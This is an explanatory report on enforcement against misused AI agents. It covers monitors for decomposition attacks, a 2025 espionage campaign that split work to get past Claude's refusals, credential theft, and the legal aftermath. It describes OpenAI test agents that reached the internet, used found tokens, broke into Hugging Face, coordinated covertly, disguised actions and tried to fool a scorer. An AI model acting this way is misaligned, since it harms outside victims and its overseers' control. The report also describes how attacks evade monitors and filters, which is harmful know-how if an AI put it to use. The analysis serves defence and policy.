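Suppose a task needs 60 answers and the provider blocks an account at its tenth suspicious request. Each account yields nine answers, so the operator needs at least seven accounts. The monitor adds 42 hours of work if each account requires a separate verified identity that takes six hours to obtain, as in the earlier illustration, but only 42 minutes if an agent can open each account in six minutes.

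The operator can keep all of these accounts by stopping after nine requests on each. The monitor then forces him to use more accounts but flags none of them. The provider could instead block accounts at the fifth request, which would force him to use 15 of them, but it would also block more honest customers whose work looks similar.

Linking accounts is more effective. If a shared payment card or network address shows that the seven accounts belong together, the provider can count their requests together and block all seven at the tenth request, so the operator gets only nine answers from seven identities.

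### Linking requests across accounts

Attackers can avoid using the same cards and addresses across accounts, but the pieces of a task may still resemble one another. Brown and colleagues' 2026 monitor scores each request for suspicion and groups it with similar requests from all customers. When a group has enough moderately suspicious requests from different accounts, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether to refuse the latest request.

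An ordinary monitor, which sees one conversation at a time, caught only about 20% of attacks that used GPT-5.2 subagents, at a modest rate of false alarms. It caught nearly every attack that split the task within a single conversation. To compare the new monitor with ordinary ones, Brown and colleagues hid attacks by subagents in simulated traffic and counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any part of it. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% of attacks while interrupting 1.47% of harmless conversations. The best ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same rate of false alarms.

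That improvement is useful, but it shrank as harmless traffic grew, and a large provider probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. At a false-alarm rate of 1.47%, a provider with a million conversations a day would wrongly interrupt 14,700 of them. Customers might tolerate losing one answer this way, but not losing their accounts.

The monitor groups requests by their content, so it is closer to a behaviour-based safeguard than to an account ban. It could work equally well against a deliberate attacker, a company whose agent has gone wrong, or an agent with no operator, as long as the requests go to the same provider.

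Grouping requests by content can't always reveal whether a single attacker is behind them, even with better software. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which three accounts request pieces A, B and C of a harmful program. The accounts could belong to three strangers who each need one piece for honest work, or to one attacker who combines the answers on his own computer. The provider receives identical requests either way, so it can't distinguish the two situations by analyzing the requests.

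Sun and colleagues work out how well the best possible monitor could do in these conditions. If the attacker gets one try at each piece and honest requests come from accounts that look just as new as his, the lowest achievable rate of successful attacks is

max(0, 1 − B/D)

B is the average number of honest requests the monitor blocks, and D is the number it would have to block to stop every attack. One of the paper's examples has 91 harmful tasks split into 365 pieces in total, with one matching honest request for each piece. Blocking one piece stops a task, but the monitor can't tell the attacker's request from the matching honest one and has to treat them alike. D is therefore 91, or about 25% of the 365 honest requests. If the provider is willing to block only 1% of them, B is 3.65 and 96% of attacks succeed.

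The monitor does much better if honest customers return under accounts that the provider recognises, because it can then be stricter with newcomers. Retries remove this advantage, because a blocked attacker learns what to change while the monitor gets no feedback on whether it blocked an attacker or an honest customer. In one experiment, an attacker who learned only from which requests got through succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who never changed approach.

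Sun and colleagues also tried practical monitors, including an adaptation of Brown and colleagues' design. None stopped the attacks without blocking more than 1% of the honest requests for the same pieces. The two papers' results differ largely because they tested on different traffic. Brown and colleagues mixed their attacks with general coding and web tasks, so the attacks stood out somewhat. Sun and colleagues matched each piece with honest requests for exactly the same thing. Many honest users probably request the same ordinary programming function, but few request the same unusual step in virology, so grouping requests by content should work better in biology than in hacking.

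For the harder cases, Sun and colleagues conclude that a provider needs something beyond the requests themselves, such as reliable links between identities, a cost for each new identity, or control over how customers use the answers. The first two would make the provider rely on identity checks again.

Searching across accounts also reduces users' privacy. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026), which proposes a similar monitor, notes that a provider would have to keep and search sensitive conversation histories. It adds that if attackers spread their requests over several providers, each provider would still miss the requests sent to the others.

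Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one such operation, which came to light in April 2026. A China-based studio ran dating apps that used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 real users in two weeks. A second company's model suggested replies for paid human workers, and an image-editing model made the profile pictures. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and no single exchange revealed the fraud. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with the other AI companies involved.

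### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-known attack by subagents is a suspected Chinese state group's espionage campaign against about thirty organisations, which Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how the group's software split each intrusion into jobs, such as scanning a network, testing a password or extracting data, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

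Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work, but people chose the targets and approved the move from scanning to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to steal. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Anthropic estimates that each intrusion campaign needed perhaps four to six important human decisions.

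Splitting up the work got the group past Claude's refusals for a while, but the sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect it. The company then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them, warning affected organisations and working with the authorities.

Ten days is quick for an investigation, but Claude took only two to six hours to search a victim's database and extract what was valuable. Even at six hours each, an account that Anthropic found only on the last day would have had time for forty of these jobs in a row.

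The bans also came too late for some victims. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and found evidence that the group had already passed its access to other teams. Closing a Claude account doesn't remove a back door from a victim's network or recover stolen files. Anthropic announced no arrests, and it couldn't tell whether the work continued on another model because it could see only the group's use of Claude.

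Brown and colleagues cite the campaign in their 2025 benchmark as evidence that account-level enforcement is feasible against attackers who split up their work. That seems fair, but they also note that Anthropic didn't say how the group had spread its activity over accounts. The case is therefore weak evidence of how well enforcement would work against an operator with hundreds of unconnected identities.

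Counting hacking techniques would not have singled the group out either. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compared 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking. The espionage group received the maximum risk score of 100 but used only 30 catalogued techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users. The paper attributes the difference in scores to how the group linked those techniques through agents.

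### When one ban stops every subagent

Subagents can make enforcement easier because they often share one account, whereas each member of a criminal gang might have their own. A monitor can then infer the task's purpose from a single request history, and one ban cuts off every subagent. The volume of requests may also attract attention, since no human customer sends several a second for hours.

This argument is strongest when the operator means no harm, because an honest company has no reason to spread its subagents across false identities and will want to stop them itself once it learns of a problem. If the price-monitoring agent had fifty subagents on one account, suspending that account would halt their model calls within moments, but it might not cancel actions they had already scheduled on other services.

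With a hostile operator, the argument holds only if he depends on that provider and can't easily replace the account. Anthropic accuses Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's reasoning and train its own models on it. Those accounts were easy to replace. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to trace accounts like these to the organisation behind them and act against the whole set.

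One account may also serve several operators. Anthropic found an account that a reseller used to pass along requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom wanted help with a grant application for research on viruses related to smallpox. A ban would cut off all of these customers, but it wouldn't identify them or stop them from going to another reseller.

The effect of a ban depends partly on where the operator keeps the plan. Anthropic also banned a group of Chinese-speaking hackers whose lead agents sent out swarms of subagents. Their system saved its target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions so that each new session could continue from the last. If an operator keeps such files on his own machines, a ban stops every subagent, but he can resume the campaign from another account.

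## Agents acting under borrowed credentials

An agent that uses somebody else's password or key doesn't have to open or buy an account, as an operator who rotates between accounts does. The service's records show the agent's activity as that of an existing customer. If the service bans the account, the customer loses it, but the agent can still use any other credentials it holds.

### Lent, found and stolen

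Who a ban affects, and whether that person did anything wrong, depends on whether the user lent the agent the credential or the agent found or stole it.

| How the agent got the credential | What the receiving service sees | Whom a ban hits | Did the account holder do anything wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user lent it | The user's normal login, often from the user's own computer | The user who started the agent | Perhaps, if the service forbids sharing or the user supervised the agent badly |
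| The agent found it | A valid key, usually from an unfamiliar machine | A customer who may never have heard of the agent | Carelessness at most |
| The agent stole it | A valid key, sometimes from the victim's own machines | The victim | Usually not |

A user can lend a login by giving the agent a password, or by letting it work in a browser where the user is already logged in. The website recognises that browser by a session cookie, a piece of data that keeps the user logged in from page to page. The cookie is the same whether a person or an agent is clicking. A ban still reaches the user, who chose to start the agent and could have watched it more closely. Courts have to decide separately whether the user's permission also makes the agent's visit lawful.

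Companies lend logins to their own agents too. OpenAI gave many of its research agents one shared login to Artifactory, its internal store of software packages. In May 2026, agents that were supposed to be working separately began leaving each other notes there, such as "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The shared login already let them write files, so they didn't have to break in. OpenAI also couldn't tell from the login alone which agent had left a note.

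Hackers can exploit the fact that agents now routinely hold credentials. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), a suspected North Korean group broke into cryptocurrency companies and created new access tokens for the companies' code on GitHub. The group named the tokens after Microsoft's Copilot assistant to make them look like they belonged to an ordinary AI tool.

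A service usually can't tell whether a stranger using a valid key found it or stole it. The difference matters more for prevention, because customers can avoid publishing their keys but can do little about a thief who takes them from a company they trusted.

An attacker who steals the key to a model account can make requests under the victim's identity. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* describes how an attacker found an exposed control panel for an agent run by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and prompted the agent to reveal its model key. The attacker used the key for about three weeks and consumed credits that METR valued at about $600,000. However thoroughly the model provider had checked METR's identity, its logs would still have linked the attacker's requests to METR.

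Criminals also sell this kind of access. In 2026 Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, handled several cases in which intruders used a victim's cloud account to run AI models. Help Net Security reports that the charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a day and reached $1 million in the worst cases. Underground shops resell the access for between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure use). The buyer gets a model account without passing an identity check, and police who trace the account are led to the victim. In the earlier calculation, stolen keys reduce both c, the cost of a replacement account, and p, the chance of being identified. However, Biometric Update reports that the average advertised price of an account more than doubled during the year.

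### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a test in which agents must exploit weaknesses in software. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be especially persistent. They were not supposed to have internet access. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests, because it wanted to know what the models could do without them.

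Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI says that 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from that group. Agents that couldn't solve their tasks looked for ways to cheat. They reached the internet through Artifactory and concluded that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have material about the test.

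At nearly every step, the agents acted under an identity that belonged to somebody else:

| Date | What the agents did | Whose identity or machine they used |
|---|---|---|
| July 9 | Began storing data and attack files at a software-storage company that OpenAI doesn't name | A user of that company, whose login was in a public archive of pasted text |
| July 9 | Took over a test application hosted by the cloud company Modal and later attacked from there | A customer of Modal |
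| July 10 | Found 14 working Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset and posted them for other agents | Hugging Face users |
| July 11 | Obtained credentials from Hugging Face's servers and began running commands on them | Hugging Face |
| July 12 | Connected the application on Modal to Hugging Face's private network | Hugging Face |
| July 13 | Downloaded private source code | Hugging Face |

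OpenAI's agents had found other tokens before these 14. In May, agents on unrelated work used six exposed Hugging Face tokens and set up a relay on Hugging Face's platform through which they could reach other websites. OpenAI has no evidence that this contributed to the July intrusion, but it suggests that the use of found tokens in July was not an isolated event.

Once the agents could run commands on one Hugging Face server, they gained administrator-level access to several of the company's computer clusters in less than 13 hours. They ran code on 41 servers, took credentials for the company's code, cloud and messaging systems, and copied four private code repositories. The agents had also broken into one Modal customer's application, which didn't require a login. Modal confirmed that its own platform remained secure.

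Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions, according to a summary reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Most of them failed (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face thinks agents differ from human attackers mainly in how many routes they can try and how fast they replace the ones that fail.

METR and Redwood Research sent three researchers to OpenAI to examine the agents' behavior in the incident. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that roughly 1,200 agents used a shared message board that OpenAI had never approved. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. These counts are approximate because the researchers spent only six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the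 analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. They also found that agents had disguised some of their actions, though only on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

It would be hard to name one agent as the intruder, even with full access to the transcripts. OpenAI had started the agents separately, each with its own task, rather than as subagents of one lead agent, and they organised themselves afterwards. One agent found the 14 tokens, and others could use them. Another agent, which had joined the board some ten hours after it began, gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

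Hugging Face believed that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. On either account, nobody at OpenAI had asked for the attack on Hugging Face, and agents joined it even though they identified it as outside their assigned tasks.

### How the two companies made the connection

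Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of agents, but the company didn't know which model the agents ran on or whether a provider hosted that model. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but couldn't name a suspect.

The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected any of OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that the intruder was its own agent.

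On July 19 OpenAI's security software raised an alert about unusual activity in its internal systems, where agents in later runs were still breaking things. Investigators followed the evidence to the account at the unnamed storage company and found credentials for Hugging Face in its files. On July 20 they contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials replaced. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own break-in. Its investigation had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. OpenAI made the incident public on July 21.

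Identifying the operator took a week from the end of the attack and depended on two companies comparing their findings. The operator, OpenAI, is one of the best-known companies in the field and cooperated as soon as it understood what had happened, so the delay was not due to hiding. A standard way for companies to exchange such clues might have made identification faster.

### Why bans and identity checks had nothing to act on

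Hugging Face could have banned all 14 users whose tokens the agents had found. Those users would have lost their accounts, but the agents would have continued with the credentials they had since taken from Hugging Face's own servers, which the company couldn't usefully ban.

Stricter identity checks would not have helped. If Hugging Face had asked every user for a passport, the 14 users could have shown theirs, and their tokens would still have worked. The agents had not created those accounts, so they would never have had to pass the check.

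OpenAI, the model provider, had no customer to look up because it ran the agents itself, in a research system separate from the one that serves the public. If Hugging Face had asked every model provider to search its customers' accounts for the attack, OpenAI could have searched all of them and found nothing, because the relevant records were in its research logs. Chocron and colleagues' two views of an agent, the provider's and the victim's, both existed here, but OpenAI didn't know to look for a victim.

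The last obstacle was that the operator, OpenAI, had not decided to attack. Prosecutors and Hugging Face's lawyers might still have claims to consider, but the threat of punishment could have influenced only what OpenAI's staff did beforehand. On June 27 a monitoring tool had alerted them to agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 5, after agents had overloaded Artifactory and taken it down, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI repaired the system and restarted its hacking tests two days later. It might have waited longer if it had expected heavy penalties for an escape.

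### What worked

Hugging Face found the intrusion by looking for unusual behaviour. Its detection system uses a language model to pick out related events in security records, which it could do without identifying who was behind them.

The company then revoked and replaced the affected credentials. Revocation suits this situation much better than a ban, which closes the account and treats its owner as the offender. Revocation cancels one key and leaves the account open. The agent loses access just as it would under a ban, but an innocent user only has to create a new key, which may take a few minutes. Because a mistake does so little harm, a service can revoke a key on suspicion, without working out who was using it.

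Hugging Face's response was still too slow to protect its data. The agents moved through its systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. It is also unclear how much the defenders did to end the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs stopped early on July 12, for reasons they couldn't establish, and that activity on the message board dropped sharply towards the end of July 13.

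OpenAI's part of the clean-up on July 20 also consisted mostly of removing access. Staff deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. OpenAI says that its new monitoring, in which a model reads the agents' reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company missed the earlier warnings and made this estimate in hindsight, but it is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly.

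Filters on hosted models hindered the defenders. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but they refused because the records were full of real attack commands. The company switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. Verified access for defenders, such as OpenAI's Daybreak, is meant for this kind of work, so an identity check might have helped the investigators even though it could do nothing about the agents.

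### How agents speed up credential theft

Google Threat Intelligence Group has evidence that criminals are deliberately using agents to collect credentials. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (September 2026) covers a case from the spring that Mandiant investigated. According to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), an attacker, probably after money, broke into an organisation's cloud account and used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and some written instructions to set up a group of agents there. The attacker planned, built and ran the whole campaign in less than six hours and stole thousands of other organisations' credentials. The agents scanned for weaknesses, fixed technical problems and switched between network addresses by themselves.

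Even if "thousands" means only 2,000, that is one credential every 11 seconds. In the earlier illustration, a new verified identity required 5.9 hours of work. The figures aren't directly comparable, because most stolen credentials don't give access to a verified account with an AI company, and a thief has to find the ones that do. But agents can do that sorting too. Google found a server with software for checking and organising more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys to AI services.

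The attack traffic in the six-hour campaign came from the first victim's cloud account, so it had legitimate network addresses, and a target that traced it would have found that victim.

In September Google had not yet seen criminals run an attack from start to finish without people. By November it had found a system that, with no human involved, compared old and new versions of popular web software, worked out which flaw the update had fixed, and attacked sites that hadn't installed the update. This is evidence about break-ins more than about credentials, but many credentials are stolen in break-ins.

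None of these cases measures how much faster agents are than skilled people using ordinary scripts. Criminals automated the search for exposed keys long before language models could help them. Agents seem to add the ability to handle problems that come up along the way, which used to require a person. Google says the current tools "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch, though it expects their stealth to improve.

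### Is this just ordinary credential theft?

Many security specialists think the fuss about AI obscures a familiar problem. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that once the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion could run code, they relied mostly on exposed credentials. It says the remedy is still to give each credential as few permissions as possible, make it expire soon and monitor how machines use it. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, similarly told the Hindustan Times, in *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, that attackers mostly go after known, unfixed problems, but faster and at greater scale.

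Compromised identities underlay 83% of cloud break-ins, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026), and most of the thieves surely didn't need an autonomous agent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face found their first keys in a public dataset and an archive of pasted text, where a person could have found them too.

Short-lived credentials would stop agents from using most of the keys they find. A program gets a key that expires after, say, an hour, and has to prove its identity again to get the next one, whereas an ordinary key works until somebody cancels it. The agents found the 14 Hugging Face tokens at 09:41 on July 10 and uploaded the file that started the intrusion nearly 19 hours later. One-hour tokens would have expired by then, and probably long before the agents found them.

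Short-lived credentials are less effective against theft from a running system. On July 11, the agents first obtained a Hugging Face server's internal settings at 04:38. By 05:04, working credentials from Hugging Face were on the shared message board. A one-hour credential issued at 04:38 would still have had more than half its time left. Some of the credentials that the agents collected from Hugging Face's servers were temporary, but this gave limited protection because the agents controlled the servers and could collect new ones.

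Expiry reduces the damage in such cases, but how much remains depends on how fast the attacker works. In one case that Help Net Security describes, a network of hijacked machines used leaked credentials to make millions of calls to AI models in about 24 hours, before somebody revoked the credentials. If the total was two million, a one-hour limit would have cut it to about 83,000, which is still enough for a good deal of misuse.

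Short-lived credentials also have to be issued by some system, which attackers can exploit. In one case, attackers used language models to help harvest credentials from a developer's computer, then exploited OpenID Connect, a protocol that lets one service confirm a program's identity to another. Google Cloud says they gained full control of the victim's cloud account in under 72 hours. OpenAI's agents did something comparable inside OpenAI when they obtained the key that Artifactory used to sign its access tokens. With that key they could create a new administrator token at any time, so expiry dates no longer limited their access.

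A device-bound credential works only with a secret key locked inside one device, usually in a special chip. At login, and in some systems at later requests, the service sends a random number and the device signs it with the key. An agent that copies the credential to another machine can't produce the signature. This method would have been useful against the thieves described in Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2025) who stole session cookies to get around two-step logins. It might also have stopped OpenAI's agents from using a copied key to connect an outside machine to Hugging Face's private network.

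Device binding would not have stopped the commands that the agents ran on Hugging Face's own servers, because the keys would have been bound to those servers. The agents could use a key through the server without copying it.

So the specialists are largely right about found keys and keys that thieves copy. Better credential management would have made the Hugging Face intrusion harder, perhaps much harder, without anyone needing to know who the intruder was. Agents weaken the case mainly by shortening the time defenders have to act and by trying so many routes that they are likely to find even a single forgotten long-lived key.

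Neither measure addresses a login that a user has lent to an agent. The agent works on the user's device, in a session that the user keeps renewing, and every signature is genuine. If the agent does something its user never wanted, the service can revoke the session, but its records will still attribute the action to the user. To attribute it to the agent, the service would need the agent to log in under its own identity, with the user's permission attached.

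## Legal deterrence when no person chose the act

Even if a website could show that an agent, and not the customer whose login it was using, had done something harmful, a court would have nobody new to punish. A legal penalty deters people who can foresee it, want to avoid it and are still able to act differently. A language model can predict the sentence for breaking into a company's servers from the law in its training data, but no court can impose that sentence on it. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) explain in *Operational Agency* that US law treats an AI system as property, which has no legal duties and can't be a defendant.

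Some scholars propose making advanced AI systems legal persons, as companies are. Critics answer that such a system couldn't be imprisoned, might have no assets to pay damages, and could let its makers deflect blame. Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch wrote a long paper on punishing AI directly. The developer Laurie Voss (seldo) reports in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* that the pair made the best case they could for it, then decided that smaller legal changes would bring most of the benefit with fewer drawbacks.

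Deterrence therefore has to work on a person or company while they still have a choice. A criminal has that choice when instructing the agent, but an operator whose agent does something unexpected had it earlier, when setting the agent up.

### When the operator intends the harm

An operator who tells an agent to break into a company commits an ordinary crime with a new tool. In *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), its advice to companies, the law firm Alston & Bird expects courts to look for intent in the person who set the objective and to treat the agent as an instrument. The law already takes this approach when someone sets a dog on another person.

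Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The order created no new offence and didn't need to, because the difficulty with these operators is finding and extraditing them.

US courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge under a doctrine called willful blindness. It could apply to a trader who tells an agent to find out a rival's unpublished prices and deliberately avoids asking how. The law firm Alston & Bird thinks the doctrine could become important where companies give capable agents vague goals and avoid looking into their methods. But it applies only to people who suspected wrongdoing, so it would not cover a trader who never thought about the agent's methods, and carelessness alone is not enough for a hacking conviction.

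### The intent that hacking laws require

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. Its closest British equivalent is the Computer Misuse Act of 1990. The four most relevant offences in these laws each require a state of mind that an operator surprised by its own agent didn't have.

| Offence | What the defendant must have done | Required state of mind | What is missing if the operator didn't intend it |
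|---|---|---|---|
| CFAA, obtaining information | Accessed a protected computer without permission and obtained information | Intended the access | Intent to access the victim's computer |
| CFAA, reckless damage | Accessed a protected computer without permission and caused damage | Intended the access and was reckless about the damage | The same intent, however reckless the operator was |
| Computer Misuse Act, section 1 | Made a computer do something in order to get unauthorised access | Intended to get access and knew it was unauthorised | Both the intent and the knowledge |
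| Computer Misuse Act, section 3 | Did an unauthorised act to a computer, or caused one | Knew the act was unauthorised, and intended or was reckless about impairing the computer | Knowledge of the act |

The Hugging Face intrusion meets most elements of the first offence. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's servers without permission and copied its source code. Hugging Face then had to rebuild systems and hire outside investigators, so it had losses it could claim. The CFAA applies to "whoever" commits the offence, including companies, so OpenAI could be a defendant. But a company's intent has to come from its people, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI meant to enter Hugging Face's computers.

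Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, think prosecutors might get round this with the reckless-damage offence. They argue that a company could be recklessly disregarding a known risk if it gives a model hacking tasks, switches off its safeguards and leaves a route to the outside world. That is a fair description of recklessness, but the offence applies only to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer and then recklessly causes damage. Being reckless about whether any access will happen doesn't meet the requirement of intentional access. To convict, a court would have to treat running the test as intentional access to whatever the agents later broke into, and no court has yet ruled on how the CFAA applies to a case like this.

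Cohen and colleagues also rely on *United States v. Morris*, the case of a student whose self-copying program spread across university, government and military computers in 1988. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, although he gave the program no directions after releasing it. Schneier asked in August how OpenAI's experiment was any different. One difference is that OpenAI meant its agents to stay inside the test, while Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers and misjudged only how much damage it would do.

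Prosecutors could also combine what different employees knew. In 1987 a federal appeals court allowed this in a case against a bank, reasoning that companies divide knowledge among their staff. Combining what OpenAI's staff knew in early July would show that the company knew of agents taking over one of its internal systems, but not that it intended to enter Hugging Face's. Alston & Bird says that ignored warnings and disabled safety controls could influence a court's view of intent, so the operator might fare worse in court after a second incident of this kind.

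British law gives a similar result. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) finds that the intent required by section 1 appears to be absent. Section 3 seems more promising because it covers "causing an act to be done", which could describe deploying an agent. HSF Kramer, another law firm, doubts that this is enough. It reads recklessness in section 3 as concerning the harm that a deliberate act against a computer might do, and this doesn't seem to cover someone who didn't know the act would happen.

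When a company's machine does harm and the company lacks intent, prosecutors may charge the person who was closest to the machine. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, although investigators had found that the company disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking. They charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment. Mukherjee and Chang worry that the same could happen with agents, and that a person with little control over the system would be blamed. In a case like OpenAI's, the obvious person to charge would be an employee on call that weekend, who had probably not designed the test or decided to switch off the filters.

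### Whose access is it when an agent uses your login?

Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity concerns a simpler case, in which a user lends an agent a login and asks it to shop. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can find and buy things on Amazon from the user's account. Before the launch, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's agents were not welcome. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block it, and Amazon sued in November 2025.

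In March 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to keep its agents off Amazon. She relied on a 2016 decision against Power Ventures, a company that had used Facebook members' logins with their consent. As Mondaq's *Authorized By The User, Blocked By The Platform* explains, that decision lets a website revoke an outside company's access even when the website's users have given permission.

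Perplexity appealed. At the hearing, according to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia, one of the judges asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" The Ninth Circuit cancelled the order on August 4 without having to answer that question, because it decided that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions on where to click, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) says this arrangement decided the case. The court found that the user had accessed Amazon and called the assistant "a tool, not a person".

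The court also feared that Amazon's reading of the CFAA could make criminals of ordinary people who use an AI browser. The CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, so judges are supposed to resolve its ambiguities in the defendant's favour.

The court did not hold that a user's permission is enough to let an agent in. It left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, and said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service, which bind the users. In comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman points out that if the software company isn't the legally relevant actor, its customers may be exposed instead.

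On September 10 the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. Amazon then changed its approach and filed an amended complaint on September 21 that relies on contract law, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, a Meta agent. Customers who sent Muse to the store got a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating conditions "to which our customers have agreed". By December 1 a judge had trimmed some of the amended claims against Perplexity but let those about its iPhone and iPad assistant proceed, according to Eslinger (2026) in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*.

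The ruling offers little protection to an operator in OpenAI's position. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* lists facts that might have changed the result, including that the agent acted without a specific instruction from a user or bypassed technical access restrictions. Both were true of the Hugging Face intrusion. But even if the agents were tools through which OpenAI accessed Hugging Face, a prosecutor would still have to prove that OpenAI did so intentionally.

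### When there is no operator

If an agent has escaped by copying itself and runs without an operator, the only people left to sanction are those who made its escape possible. They might be the developer whose security failed, an employee who helped it, or somebody who started a downloadable model and left it running. The law can deter them only before the escape. A large fine afterwards might pay for some of the damage, but it would not change what the agent did next.

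Liability might also be hard to impose. The longer an agent runs, the less clearly a particular harm results from the developer's original mistake, especially if the agent has changed its own software. If the model has been widely downloaded, investigators may never learn which of many thousands of users started the agent.

The authorities can still stop an agent by seizing the machine it runs on, if they can find it, but this doesn't deter anyone. In 2015 a Swiss art collective gave a bot $100 a week in bitcoin to buy random goods on illegal markets, and it bought ten ecstasy pills. Police held the bot for three months, dropped the case and returned everything except the drugs.

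### Liability without intent

Civil law is more useful than criminal law when nobody meant any harm, because a victim can often win damages without proving intent. Under California negligence law, people have to pay for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, a rule the Legislature restated when it analysed a new bill on AI. HSF Kramer thinks negligence claims raise fewer conceptual problems than criminal charges, since a court can ask familiar questions about how the operator designed a test and what safeguards it had.

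A negligence claim against OpenAI would probably begin with the company's own research. OpenAI staff helped write the May 2026 paper on ExploitGym, the hacking test that the agents were taking in July. GPT-5.5 obtained the secret string that marks success in 210 tasks, but only 120 of these counted, because in the other 90 the model had exploited a different weakness from the one it was assigned. The model was also tested with OpenAI's normal filters switched on, and they blocked every attempted exploit. A plaintiff could argue that OpenAI knew its models strayed from their assigned targets and knew how to stop them.

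OpenAI could reasonably answer that the test was meant to find out what the models could do without filters. People have compared this to taking the brakes off a car for a crash test. OpenAI relied on isolating the agents instead of on filters. The argument would then be about whether that isolation was good enough, and by July 5 staff knew that agents had taken control of the software store that connected the test to the outside.

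In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This rule comes from Assembly Bill 316, which the governor signed in October 2025 and which took effect in January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. The office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, presented it as a way to ensure accountability when AI causes harm.

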